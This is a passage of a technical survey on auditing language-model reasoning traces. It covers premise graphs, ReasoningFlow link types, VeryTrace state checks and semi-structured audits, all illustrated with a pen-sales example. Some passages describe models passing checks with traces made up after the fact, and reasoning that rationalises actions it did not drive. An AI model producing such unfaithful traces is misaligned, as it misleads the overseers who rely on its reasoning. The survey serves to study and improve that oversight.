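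Most of GPT-OSS-120B's improvement came from accepting fewer segments, both good and bad. It accepted good segments 16 percentage points more often than bad ones when judging directly, and 17 points more often in the audit. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged directly, the gap was 31 points. On the mathematics, the audit raised the balanced score of two of the four open models and lowered that of the other two. These results don't show that auditing with the graph works better than having a strong model judge directly.

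The audit gives a reason for each verdict. In one clinical case, a patient who had recovered from testicular pain had mildly enlarged veins in the scrotum and a narrowed urinary opening. The model concluded that he needed no further imaging or referral. The audit marked this conclusion unsupported because every candidate pair of premises included a statement that had no support. The physicians marked it wrong because he needed a yearly ultrasound.

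But the audit also orphaned an earlier statement, which the physicians had accepted, that an emergency was unlikely because there was no fever or sudden severe pain. The distance rule may be the cause. The statement is the fifth segment and rests on the case description, which is the first, so the program would have deleted the link between them if it was only "implied".

Orphans made up 38–46% of clinical segments and 26–32% of mathematical ones, while unsupported segments made up 6–10% and 23–33% respectively. Kohli and colleagues take this to mean that mathematical reasoning tends to fail through broken chains and clinical reasoning through claims with no anchor. They may be right, but clinical reasoning relies more on weak support and the program deletes weak links, so the deletions may have created some of the clinical orphans.

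### Steps that rest on documents

Often the premises are in a document given to the model. For *GRACE*, Pham, Le and Luu (2026) collected step-by-step answers from ten models to questions about supplied passages. They call a step faithful to its context if the passages support it or it follows validly from them. This definition concerns only the text, and they distinguish it from whether a trace reflects how the model decided.

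Three language models judged 160,000 of these traces. For the test set, Pham and colleagues picked 437 traces on which the judges disagreed and had people label all 2,044 steps. Among the traces with at least one ungrounded step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. These traces were chosen to be hard, so the share may differ in everyday use, but the result is more evidence that a right answer doesn't reliably indicate grounded steps.

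One of their error types, "evidence neglect", covers steps where the model claims that information is missing when the passage contains it. A check against only the cited premises would tend to miss this error because the overlooked sentence is not among them, so the checker needs the whole document.

*GRACE* doesn't link steps to each other, so its labels don't show whether an error is new or inherited. The 38 pens, the 28 left and the $56 would all be ungrounded under its definition. The best detector, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 81 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Judging one step at a time instead of the whole trace at once doesn't always improve detection. It lowered Gemma-4-31B's score from 77.5 to 67.3 and raised Qwen3.5-27B's from 74.6 to 75.6. Both models had the full passages in either case, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of hiding irrelevant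 premises.

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, test whether cited evidence makes any difference. The model writes a trace in which every claim cites numbered passages. A second model, the verifier, estimates the probability p₁ that the claim follows from the full context. A program then replaces the contents of the cited passages with the word "REDACTED", and the verifier gives a new probability, p₀. The method compares the two using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability is from another:

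KL(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

The claim passes if KL(p₁ ‖ p₀) is at least KL(τ ‖ p₀), where τ is the confidence that the evidence has to justify, for example 0.75. Suppose p₁ is 0.90 and p₀, the probability after redaction, is 0.05. The divergence is then 2.38 and the requirement is 1.70, so the claim passes. If p₀ is instead 0.85, the divergence is 0.011 and the requirement is 0.034, so the claim fails because it looks almost as likely without its evidence.

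If p₀ is below τ and the evidence makes the claim more likely, the formula simplifies, and the claim passes exactly when p₁ reaches τ. The redacted version therefore affects the verdict mainly for claims that already look likely without their evidence.

Karim and colleagues ran the test on reading-comprehension questions with Llama 3.1 8B, and a trace passed only if it did so under each of four ways of removing the evidence. With all the evidence removed, the verifier's average probability was only 0.04, so the verdicts there probably depended mostly on p₁. About 21% of the traces passed. Of these, 83% had the right answer, but so did 62% of the flagged traces, so a flag is a weak sign of a wrong answer.

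Redaction also changes what the verifier reads, not what the model had in its context when it wrote the trace. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass with a trace made up after the fact.

### When more than one set of premises would do

As the 26 pens showed earlier, a step can have several minimal premise sets, which is a problem for all these methods. Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, allow for this in their definition of a reasoning graph. They write q for the question and σ(A) for the premises of step A, and require that

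σ(A) ∈ min { S : q, S ⊢ A }

where S ranges over sets of earlier steps and ⊢ means that the step is "locally derivable". The right-hand side is the collection of all the minimal sets that are enough, and the graph records one of them. The definition doesn't say which.

A reference that lists only one set of premises per step will then count some good answers as wrong. If the reference for "26 left" is the question plus the 36 pens, an extractor that names only the question gets a recall of 50%, although the question alone is enough. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that, in a formal reasoning contest, a program that picked out the premises relevant to a conclusion differed from the reference on 16 of 190 problems, largely because the premises overlapped.

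The same example shows a problem with the minimality condition. Every correct step in a word problem follows from the question, given enough work. Strictly speaking, then, the 36 pens are never a necessary premise for the 26, because the step can be verified without them. The word "locally" is meant to rule this out by limiting how much work a single step may contain, but it sets no exact limit. Two graphs of the same solution can therefore differ because the extractors differ in skill. A strong extractor might link the $52 directly to the question, while a weaker one would draw a chain of links.

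The hypergraph of Kohli and colleagues can store several premise sets for one statement, which avoids having to choose one. But it records premises that could support a statement, which may not be the ones the text relies on. Suppose a model writes "The shop has 38 pens. So 26 are left." The search may find that the question supports the 26 and mark the second sentence as supported, even though that sentence doesn't follow from the first. This should matter to an auditor who wants to know whether the argument works, though it may not matter to one who only wants to know whether the answer is safe to use.

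### Links that the author never made

Extractors can also repair an argument while describing it. One human-written proof that Ansari and Liza checked concludes that some German politician sat in both the Prussian State Parliament and the Nazi Reichstag. It cites the premise that Heinrich Schmidt was a member of both, but omits the premise that he was a German politician. The solver detected the gap because it used only the cited premise.

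An extractor would probably have filled the gap without reporting it. Mukherjee and colleagues prompt the model for premises that make the step "fully verifiable", so a capable model is likely to list both. The resulting graph would show a better argument than the text contains. Most of the failed steps that Ansari and Liza found were of this kind, so an extractor that fills gaps could hide many of them. PARC's reference labels can also hide gaps. The instructions given to o1-preview counted general mathematical principles as part of Step 0, so a solution that relies on an unstated theorem shows no missing premise.

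The temptation is greater when the text leaves out a premise, making the argument what logicians call an enthymeme. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) fills the gap with chains of one to three premises written by a language model. Its evaluation tests how well a system classifies fixed chains of this sort, some helpful and some not. It doesn't test whether the person making the argument had any of those premises in mind, which often can't be determined from the text alone.

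One precaution is to record how explicit each link is. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) prompts the extractor to give every link a confidence between 0 and 1. A link gets 1.0 if the step states or plainly applies the premise and less if the link is only implied, and the extractor leaves out anything below 0.3. An auditor could then run the checks twice, with and without the implied links, and look at the steps whose verdict changes. These scores are still the extractor's own estimates. If the original text has citations, comparing the extracted links with the written ones and reading the steps where they differ is a firmer test.

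## How are plans, doubts and corrections represented?

Premise links suit a solution in which every sentence is a claim and the model retracts none of them. But reasoning models also write down plans, doubts, guesses and second attempts. The first version of ReasoningFlow (Lee et al., 2025) includes a trace about a sound source that moves towards an observer at 0.6 times the speed of light. QwQ-32B-Preview calculates that the observer hears 1000 Hz and then writes "Wait, is that correct?" It gives a general formula, replaces it with another version, writes that it used this version earlier, and keeps its answer of 1000 Hz.

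A question such as "Wait, is that correct?" can't be true or false, so no premises entail it. An extractor that looks only for premises must either leave the question out or invent premises for it. Plans and reflections like this one made up 29% of the nodes in the 30 traces that Lee and colleagues annotated by hand for that version, and only 41% of the links ran from a premise to a conclusion.

Automatic checkers also flag errors in plans and reflections, even though these make no claim that could be wrong. Lee and colleagues examined leading process reward models, which are classifiers trained to score the steps of a solution. In long traces, 24–51% of the errors these models flagged were in plans and reflections.

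Statements that the model later takes back cause a different problem. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) collects the equations in a trace and uses an algebra program to mark each one true or false. If a model writes "3 × 12 = 38" and corrects it two lines later, the false equation stays on the list with no record that the model withdrew it.

Assumptions made for the sake of argument are even harder to represent. To prove that no square number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, a model might start by supposing that one does, then derive a contradiction. The supposition is false and doesn't follow from anything. A method that follows premise links from bad steps would probably mark the supposition as an error and everything derived from it as an accumulation error, even though the proof is valid.

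### Eight kinds of node and fourteen kinds of link

The 2026 version of ReasoningFlow gives every node and link a type. The three main node types are reasoning (the model derives something), planning (it states what to do next) and reflection (it comments on an earlier node). Five others cover facts from memory, restatements, assumptions, examples and conclusions (answers the model proposes along the way or at the end). The user's question has a separate label, context.

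Annotators split a sentence into separate nodes if its parts serve different purposes. For example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" becomes a reasoning node and a planning node.

The links fall into four groups:

| Group | Link | What it connects |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | infer | a premise to what follows from it |
| | execute | a plan to the step that carries it out |
| | restate | a statement to a later copy or paraphrase |
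| | elaborate-fact | a general fact to a more specific one |
| | exemplify | a concept to an example of it |
| Plan | proceed | whatever prompts a plan to the plan |
| | verify | a statement to a plan to check it |
| | decompose | a plan to one of its parts |
| | backtrack | a plan to an alternative plan |
| Reflect | positive | a statement to a remark that approves of it |
| | negative | a statement to a remark that rejects or doubts it |
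| | uncertain | a statement to a remark that expresses uncertainty |
| Validate | support | a statement to a separately derived one that agrees |
| | attack | a statement to one that contradicts or corrects it |

An infer link is what earlier schemes call a premise link, and Lee and colleagues keep the rule that a node should have all the links needed to check it and no others. All links run forward in the text, so the graph is still a DAG. An attack link therefore runs from the statement under attack to the later statement that attacks it, which looks backwards at first.

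Linguists have long drawn similar diagrams of news articles and essays, often as trees whose links never cross. Lee and colleagues calculate that they would have to delete about 43% of the links in their own graphs to turn them into trees of this kind.

### A slip and a "wait"

Suppose a model solves the pen problem like this, with the whole question as node 0:

| Node | Text | Type | Links from earlier nodes |
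|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First I need the number of pens. | planning | proceed from 0 |
| 2 | 3 × 12 = 38. | reasoning | infer from 0, execute from 1 |
| 3 | So 38 − 10 = 28 are left. | reasoning | infer from 0 and 2 |
| 4 | Wait, let me check the multiplication. | planning | verify from 2 |
| 5 | The shop has 3 boxes of 12. | restatement | restate from 0 |
| 6 | 3 × 12 is 36, not 38. | reasoning | infer from 0, execute from 4, attack from 2 |
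| 7 | So 26 are left. | reasoning | infer from 0 and 6, attack from 3 |
| 8 | That looks right. | reflection | positive from 7 |
| 9 | The rest bring in 26 × $2 = $52. | conclusion | infer from 0 and 7 |

The graph contains two results for the same multiplication, and only the attack link from (2) to (6) shows which one the model kept. An auditor can also see that the answer uses the correction, because the infer links behind the $52 lead back through (7) and (6) to the question. If the model had corrected the multiplication but still multiplied 28 by $2, the conclusion would have an infer link from (3), which depends on the withdrawn 38, and the graph would show that the correction had not affected the answer.

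Node (6) has an infer link from the question, not from (5), even though (5) is right next to it. Under the annotation guide, annotators link to the original when the same information appears more than once, so that a restatement doesn't count as new evidence. A support link marks new evidence because it requires a separate derivation. If the model had added 12 + 12 + 12 and got 36 again, that step would get a support link from (6).

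The guide also distinguishes a negative remark from an attack such as (6), which supplies a replacement. "That can't be right" after (2) would be a reflection with a negative link, because it says only that something is wrong.

### How well people and models draw the links

Four of the researchers tested the scheme on 31 traces that QwQ-32B-Preview had written for problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Two of them independently annotated each trace. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.89 for node types and 0.92 for links, which covers both whether two nodes are connected and how. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and values above 0.8 are usually considered reliable.

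That agreement is impressive for such a detailed scheme, though the annotators were among its designers and all worked from the same division into nodes. People who had only the written guide might agree less. In one sentence the annotators disagreed about, the model identifies a point as a midpoint and proposes using the midpoint formula to locate another point. One annotator labeled the sentence as reasoning and the other as a plan. Such a disagreement also affects the links, because a step that follows a plan gets an execute link instead of an infer link.

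Language models then annotated the 1,260 traces in the main dataset, which come from five models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and debate topics. For each node, the annotating model lists the incoming links and their types. Lee and colleagues chose the annotators by testing several on the hand-annotated traces:

| Compared with the hand annotations | Nodes, F1 | Links, F1 | Links, alpha |
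|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.44 |

The last column is on the same scale as the 0.92 agreement between people, so even the best model fell well short of human agreement on links. Its F1 of 0.65 means that roughly a third of the links it drew were not in the hand annotation, and that it missed about as many. Gemini-3.1-Pro drew the links for most of the dataset, and Gemini-3-Flash annotated the 289 traces on which Gemini-3.1-Pro's service kept failing.

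Lee and colleagues also report a much better figure for links, 0.87, based on 30 automatically annotated traces that one person checked and corrected. This is an easier test because, as with the hand check of PARC's reference labels, a reviewer may accept a link that they wouldn't have drawn. A missing link is also easy to overlook in a trace with hundreds of nodes. Lee and colleagues expect a lower score in a comparison with graphs drawn from scratch.

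Any single link in the large dataset may therefore be wrong. Averages over thousands of links are more reliable if the errors cancel out, but some errors are systematic. For instance, the annotator tends to mislabel facts, reflections and conclusions as reasoning.

### What the graphs showed

A program finds a behaviour by searching the graphs for a small pattern. In the first version, the pattern for a successful check was a statement with a verify link to a plan that leads to a later node supporting the statement. Counts of the simplest patterns, each made of two typed nodes and the link between them, form a profile of each model.

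The profiles of the reasoning models were very similar. Lee and colleagues compared profiles using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence was 0.010 between the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, and 0.083 between their counterparts Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, which were not trained for long reasoning. The task affected the profiles more than the model did. Debate traces often move from one plan to the next as the model lists its arguments, while mathematics traces have more chains of inference.

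Earlier research mostly looked at checks of a finished answer, but the graphs contain many more checks of intermediate steps (19.1 per trace) than of the whole answer (6.1). Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Verification Dilemma*, had GPT-5 classify four models' rechecks of intermediate results in mathematics problems, and about 85–95% only confirmed the existing result. Checks of the whole answer change even less. In a study of eight reasoning models, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, found that over 90% of reflections after a first answer left it unchanged, and that usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer.

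Checks that lead to an explicit correction look more useful. Lee and colleagues had a language model judge the steps joined by attack links, and it accepted 64% of the original steps and 84% of the corrections. The corrections also fed into a correct final answer more often than the original steps did (20% against 5%).

The 64% is puzzling, though, because the model shouldn't need to correct steps that were right. If each original step has one correction, the judge accepted both steps in at least 48% of the pairs, although an attack link should mark a contradiction or a correction. Some of the links may be wrong. The judge may also have missed errors, or accepted two incompatible steps because each followed from its own premises, since it saw only nodes up to two links away. Lee and colleagues checked 153 of the errors the judge reported and found that 61% were clearly errors, 19% were somewhat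 wrong and 20% were not errors. That check doesn't cover errors the judge missed. Corrections probably improve the steps, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

A model's comments on its own steps also give some indication of whether those steps are correct. In the mathematics and science traces of the three reasoning models, the judge accepted 78% of the steps the model had approved, 66% of those it was unsure about and 46% of those it had rejected. An auditor could use the doubts to decide where to look first, although nearly half of the rejected steps passed the judge's test. Approval is much weaker evidence, since about one approved step in five failed the test.

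These figures depend on which model draws the graph. On DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, Gemini's annotations gave 78% for approved steps and 49% for rejected ones. GPT-5.1's annotations gave 79% and 63%, so approved steps still had the higher figure, but the gap shrank from 29 points to about 15.

A correlation between the comments' wording and correctness doesn't establish that the comments show what a model believes, a possibility Lee and colleagues raise. Their own comparison showed that the written links match causal measurements poorly.

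Assumptions are rare, at 2.8% of nodes, and two patterns account for 42% of them. In 161 places, a later reasoning step attacks an assumption, as in a proof by contradiction. In 2,514 places, one assumption leads to the next as the model works through cases ("if it were 4", "otherwise, if it were 6"). An auditor should judge such passages by whether the steps follow from the assumption and whether the cases cover every possibility. Many of the other assumptions are guesses at a fact, such as an approximate physical constant, so it also matters whether they are right.

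### What simpler schemes lose

Annotating the dataset with fourteen kinds of link was expensive, at about $2,600, so it makes sense to ask how much a simpler scheme would lose.

One option is to label each sentence without linking it to others. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, sorted 410,991 sentences from 15 models into eight categories, such as analyse, explore, implement and verify, which they adapted from a theory of how people solve mathematics problems. GPT-5 assigned the labels and matched human labels on 86% of 7,067 test sentences. The labels show that reasoning models spend more of their text on exploring and checking than other models do. They aren't enough for an audit, because a "verify" label on node (4) of the pen trace wouldn't identify which statement the model is checking. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025)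 uses larger units. It divides a trace into a definition of the problem, a first full attempt, one or more rounds of reconsideration, and a final decision. This division doesn't show a slip that the model corrects during the first attempt, as in the pen trace.

Trees record where the model backtracked. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds them by splitting a trace at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" and labelling each piece by whether it continues, explores, backtracks or verifies. A classifier given these trees was about 5.6 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether the answer was correct than one given only the length of the trace.

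*ReJump* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) draws a tree of partial solutions and traces the order in which the model visits them, labelling each move as calculating, verifying or backtracking. In its example, three models had to make 24 from the numbers 3, 11, 11 and 12. All three found (3 − 11/11) × 12, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it directly, Grok 3 Mini Beta checked the result, and DeepSeek-R1 also tried other routes. Human reviewers accepted about 80% of the first attempts at extracting these diagrams for a set of mathematics problems.

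Both schemes give each node only one parent. If the shop also sold pencils, the total would depend on the income from pens and the income from pencils, but a tree could link it to only one of them.

*Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) does allow a node several parents, but its nodes are much bigger. A language model groups neighbouring paragraphs into steps, an average of 12 to 19 per trace when the prompt contains no worked examples. It then judges, for every pair, whether the earlier step supports, contradicts or is independent of the later one. Because its answers vary, the researchers ask many times and keep a link only if one answer is clearly the most common.

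Two ratios describe the shape of each graph. The branching ratio is the share of steps with more than one outgoing link, and the convergence ratio is the share with more than one incoming link. These correlate with accuracy at r = 0.67 and r = 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Both correlations appear to rest on only nine data points, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem. Recalculating them from the published averages for three models, each with three kinds of prompt, gives the same values. Adding worked examples to the prompt both lowered accuracy and made the graphs more linear, so the prompt could explain much of the connection between graph shape and accuracy.

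An auditor would mainly lose detail. The slip and the correction in the pen trace would probably end up in the same step, with no link between them. A "contradict" link between larger steps also wouldn't show whether the model had refuted an assumption, corrected an error or simply contradicted itself.

In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) use five link types: inference, background, observation, repetition, and one that covers both planning and checking. Their program merges repeated statements into one node, which can create loops, so the graph isn't always a DAG. They also trained a classifier on only the graph's shape and link types. It recognised 66.5% of redundant steps but only 7.9% of the steps that another model had labelled as hallucinated. None of the five link types marks a correction,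 so without the text the classifier can't distinguish "3 × 12 = 38" from "3 × 12 = 36".

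## How are actions and states represented beside statements?

In the pen problem, "the shop has 36 pens" is true before the sale and false after it. Premise links don't record this change. The graph stores the statement as node (5), and any later step can cite it, whether that step describes the shop before or after the sale. Suppose the model writes "The shop has 36 pens, so the rest bring in 36 × $2 = $72." The multiplication is right, and (5) was true when the model derived it, but it stopped being true once the ten pens were sold.

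A change of state differs from a correction. When the number of pens changes from 36 to 26, both counts are right, each at its own time, whereas a model that corrects 38 to 36 is replacing a count that was never right.

Plans and tool-use traces contain many statements that later actions make false. After a robot facing east turns left, it faces north. After an AI agent deletes a file, its earlier list of the folder's contents is out of date, even if it read the list correctly. An auditor therefore needs to know the state at each step, meaning the facts that hold at that point, as well as the premises that the step cites.

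John McCarthy's situation calculus, a logic for AI from 1963, ties each changeable fact to a situation, so "36 pens" before a sale and "26 pens" after it don't conflict. But a purely logical description must also state everything an action leaves unchanged, such as the price of the pens. This difficulty became known as the frame problem. Ordinary programs avoid it by using variables, because an assignment changes one value and leaves the rest as they were, and VeryTrace uses the same idea.

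### States, context and steps

In VeryTrace, Zhong and colleagues translate a trace into a small formal language. A state s is a partial function

s : V → D

from variable names to values, such as numbers, words or lists. It is partial because some variables may have no value yet. Each step σₜ has a type, starts from the current state sₜ and a set of premises Pₜ, and produces a new state and a claim φₜ₊₁:

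σₜ(typeₜ, sₜ, Pₜ) = (sₜ₊₁, φₜ₊₁)

The premise links are still there, with a running record of the state beside them.

The content of the problem itself, called the context, has four parts:

- Initial facts describe the start, and later steps may make them false.
- Assumptions hold throughout, such as that all pens are whole pens.
- Invariant constraints must be true in every state. A robot might have to stay off a certain square, for example.
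- Goal constraints need only be true in the final state, such as that the robot has reached its target.

There are four types of step. A COMPUTE step contains an executable assignment and the result stated in the trace. An ASSUME step brings in a premise from the context. A DEDUCE step draws a conclusion under one of four schemas: modus ponens (from "if A then B" and A, conclude B), conjunction (from A and B, conclude "A and B"), transitivity (from x = y and y = z, conclude x = z), and direct deduction (any inference that fits none of the others). A CONCLUDE step gives the answer.

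For the pen problem, the context might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Initial facts | (1) 3 boxes; (2) 12 pens in each; (3) the shop sells 10 pens; (4) the rest sell at $2 each |
| Assumption | There are no loose pens. |
| Invariant constraint | The shop never sells pens it doesn't have. |
| Goal constraint | income > 0 |
| Initial state | boxes = 3, per_box = 12, price = 2, income = 0 |

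The trace then becomes six steps:

| Step | Type | Premises | Content | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ASSUME | the assumption | There are no loose pens. | none |
| 2 | COMPUTE | facts 1 and 2, step 1 | pens = boxes * per_box | pens = 36 |
| 3 | COMPUTE | fact 3, step 2 | pens = pens - 10 | pens = 26 |
| 4 | DEDUCE (direct) | fact 4, step 3 | The pens left are the ones that sell at $2. | none |
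| 5 | COMPUTE | steps 3 and 4 | income = pens * price | income = 52 |
| 6 | CONCLUDE | step 5 | The rest bring in $52. | none |

Running the assignment in step 5 on the current state now exposes the $72 mistake, because it gives an income of 26 × 2 = 52. This works only if the translation uses the variable. If it contains "income = 36 * price" instead, the program gets 72 and the step passes.

The variables give a second record of what a step depends on. For example, step 5 can't run without values for pens and price. This record can differ from the step's list of premises, since step 5's assignment would still run if it didn't cite step 3. None of the checks in VeryTrace compares the variables a step uses with the premises it cites.

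### What a program checks and what a model checks

A program checks that every step has the fields its type requires and that its premises come earlier in the trace. It also runs the assignments and tests any constraint written as an expression, such as income > 0. A language model takes over where there is nothing to run. It judges whether each deduction follows from its premises under the stated schema, whether each assumption fits the context, whether the states respect the constraints written in words, and whether the answer follows from the claims. If any check fails, the model that wrote the trace receives the errors and their locations and tries again, up to five times. (Other researchers check claims against a program that simulates a puzzle, or reward models in training for graphs that a program can run.)

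How much a program can check depends on the subject. On competition mathematics, it handled 81% of the computation checks and 11% of the constraint checks. On puzzles about family relationships, which need little calculation, it handled 3% and 1%.

The translation calls a language model twice. The first call extracts the context from the problem alone. The second receives the problem, the context and the trace, and writes out the steps. Zhong and colleagues separate the calls because a model that has read the trace may misstate the problem to match it. For example, if a plan takes a robot across a forbidden square, a model that has seen the plan might leave out the constraint against crossing that square, and the plan would pass.

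This protects the constraints better than the assumptions. The prompt for the second call specifies the union of the extracted context and whatever the trace adds, so an assumption that the model made up while reasoning is still included. The audit then tests whether that assumption is consistent with the context, but like the premises that VeriCoT adds, it can be consistent and still be false.

### How well VeryTrace worked

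Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 30 problems from AIME 2025, on 300 planning tasks from LLM-BabyBench, in which a robot has to cross a grid around obstacles, and on CLUTRR, which asks how two people in a story are related. They compared it with plain answering, with Natural Program, and with Chain-of-Verification, in which a model writes questions to check its own draft. The figures are percentages of correct answers or successful plans:

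| Task and model | Plain | Chain-of-Verification | Natural Program | VeryTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, Llama 3.3 70B | 3.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME, Qwen3-Next Instruct | 53.3 | 73.3 | 73.3 | 80.0 |
| AIME, Qwen3-Next Thinking | 83.3 | 86.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
| Planning, Llama 3.3 70B | 8.7 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 36.3 |
| Planning, Qwen3-Next Instruct | 40.0 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 78.0 |
| Planning, Qwen3-Next Thinking | 60.3 | 70.0 | 68.3 | 89.3 |
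| CLUTRR, Llama 3.3 70B | 36.7 | 44.0 | 40.7 | 61.7 |
| CLUTRR, Qwen3-Next Instruct | 27.0 | 32.7 | 41.0 | 48.7 |
| CLUTRR, Qwen3-Next Thinking | 36.0 | 70.3 | 58.3 | 70.0 |

Only the Thinking rows compare like with like, because that model did the extraction, translation and auditing in every VeryTrace run. Llama 3.3 was in effect getting error reports from a stronger model. In the Thinking rows, the gain on planning is large. The gain on AIME over plain answering is two problems out of 30, and on CLUTRR the method ties with Chain-of-Verification. (The paper puts the CLUTRR test at 1,048 questions, but all the scores fit a sample of 300, which would make 70.3 against 70.0 a difference of one question.)

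For planning, an ablation, a test with one component removed, suggests that the explicit state and the rounds of repair probably account for most of the improvement, rather than the program. When a language model took over all the program's work on constraints and calculations, success went from 98% to 99% on small grids, from 91% to 84% on medium ones and from 82% to 77% on large ones, which is still well above the 70% of Chain-of-Verification. On AIME, however, the score fell back to 83.3%, the same as plain answering.

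Extracting the context separately raised scores on AIME (from 86.7% to 90.0%, a difference of one problem) and on small planning tasks (from 88.4% to 94.7%). It slightly lowered the score on CLUTRR (from 70.7% to 69.3%), where there are few constraints to preserve.

These scores measure answers after repair, so they are only indirect evidence about the checker. In a direct test on solutions to school word problems from the ProcessBench benchmark, where the errors are already known, the checker wrongly accepted 9.7% of faulty solutions and wrongly rejected 11.4% of good ones. It did far better than GPT-3.5-turbo did with Natural Program in 2023, though the models are years apart and the tests differ.

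The checks apply to the translated steps, not the original text, so their reliability depends on the translation. A language model rated how faithfully 400 planning traces were translated, on a scale of 1 to 10. The average was 7.72 where the checker reached the right verdict and 7.55 where it didn't. Zhong and colleagues take this as a sign that better translation improves checking. That may be true, but the gap is small compared with the spread of the ratings, and a score between 7 and 8 allows for minor omissions, any of which could be the faulty step. The traces were also easier to translate than most. The prompt for the mathematics problems already asked for numbered steps with their premises, assumptions and changes to variables.

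### Traces written as function calls

A model that writes its trace in a checkable form from the start doesn't need a translator. Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, trained a model to reason in something that looks like the log of a Python program. They call the result a Semi-Structured Reasoning Model. Part of the pen problem would look roughly like this:

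```
Calling simplify_equation('left = boxes * 12 - sold', ('boxes = 3', 'sold = 10'))...
...simplify_equation returned 'left = 36 - sold'
Calling simplify_equation('left = 36 - sold', ('boxes = 3', 'sold = 10'))...
...simplify_equation returned 'left = 26'
```

The model writes the names and descriptions of a few functions, with dots in place of the code, and then makes up the log without running anything. Each call lists the values it uses, so a reader can see if one of them is out of date. The second call takes as input the equation that the first one returned, so the text shows the link between them.

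A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model first learned to imitate traces in this format. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7, prompted with examples, had written the traces for general reasoning puzzles, mathematics problems and medical calculations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for correct answers and for keeping to the format. The format did not reduce accuracy, as the model averaged 59.9% over ten benchmarks, against 59.1% for a copy trained the same way on ordinary chains of thought.

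### Rule-based audits and typicality audits

The medical calculations show why the format is useful. The model reads a note about a patient and calculates a clinical score, either from a formula or from a list of rules that each add points. Doctors are supposed to check every rule. In an example from Leng and colleagues, the model uses the wrong measurement for one rule, skips another and doesn't check the units for a third, but still gets the right score. Training that rewards only right answers would reinforce all three errors.

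A rule-based audit (a "structured audit" in the paper) is a short query that someone writes by hand for one kind of task. To find skipped rules, for example, it compares the number of rules listed at the start with the number of calls that evaluate a rule. These are some of the results for the trained model:

| Task | Audit | Traces that failed | Answers right if failed | Answers right if passed |
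|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | One evaluation per rule | 14.0% | 21% | 47% |
| Rules | One data lookup per rule | 13.2% | 22% | 46% |
| Rules | Points added up correctly | 20.3% | 26% | 48% |
| Formulas | Arithmetic exactly right | 49.0% | 84% | 83% |

On the rule-based task, a failed audit is a fairly good sign of a wrong answer, since nearly four in five traces that skipped or repeated an evaluation ended in one. Passing is little evidence of a correct answer, because more than half of the traces that passed were also wrong. The table implies that this audit flagged only about a fifth of all the wrong answers. On the formula task, failing the arithmetic audit was unrelated to whether the answer was correct. The audit requires exact equality, while the benchmark accepts any answer within a tolerance, so many of the failures were probably harmless rounding.

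These audits mostly check the form of a trace. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was prompted to use the format rather than trained on it, failed them in fewer than 5% of its traces on the rule-based task but got only 31% of the answers right. It took the correct steps in the correct order but made mistakes in carrying them out.

A typicality audit needs no hand-written rules. It reduces each trace to its sequence of function names, fits a statistical model to many such sequences, and flags those with a low probability under the model. The fitting doesn't use the right answers. In one such audit on the formula task, 72% of answers were right in the least typical third of traces and 97% in the most typical third. With a simpler audit that only counts function names, the figures on the rule-based task were 32% and 57%.

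That is impressive for a method that ignores what the trace is about, but an unusual trace isn't necessarily wrong. Long sequences tend to get lower probabilities than short ones, so the audit may partly be detecting long calculations, which are likely to be harder. And if a model habitually skips a rule, the audit will treat traces that skip it as typical. When Leng and colleagues audited Claude Sonnet 3.5 on the rule-based task, its most typical traces were less accurate than its least typical ones (32% against 46% with one of the statistical models), although the difference was not statistically significant.

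### Reasoning that ends in a movement

Vision-language-action models control robots and cars. They take in camera images and an instruction and put out movements, and some of them write a short trace before they move. A graph of that reasoning has to begin with an image and end with an action, neither of which is a statement. For a driving model, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, draw it as a chain:

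camera images → description of the scene → justification → decision → path

The decision is a phrase such as "yield" or "turn right", and the path is a series of points for the car to follow. Entailment doesn't apply to a path, so the researchers check whether each pair of neighbours is consistent. They also compare the justification directly with the path.

They separate behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the two items in each of the five pairs are consistent. Mechanistic faithfulness requires that the text affects what the car does, and testing this means changing the text. If someone overwrites "keep lane" with "turn right", the car should turn right. A trace can pass all five comparisons and still be a rationalisation, because the model may have worked out the path directly from the images.

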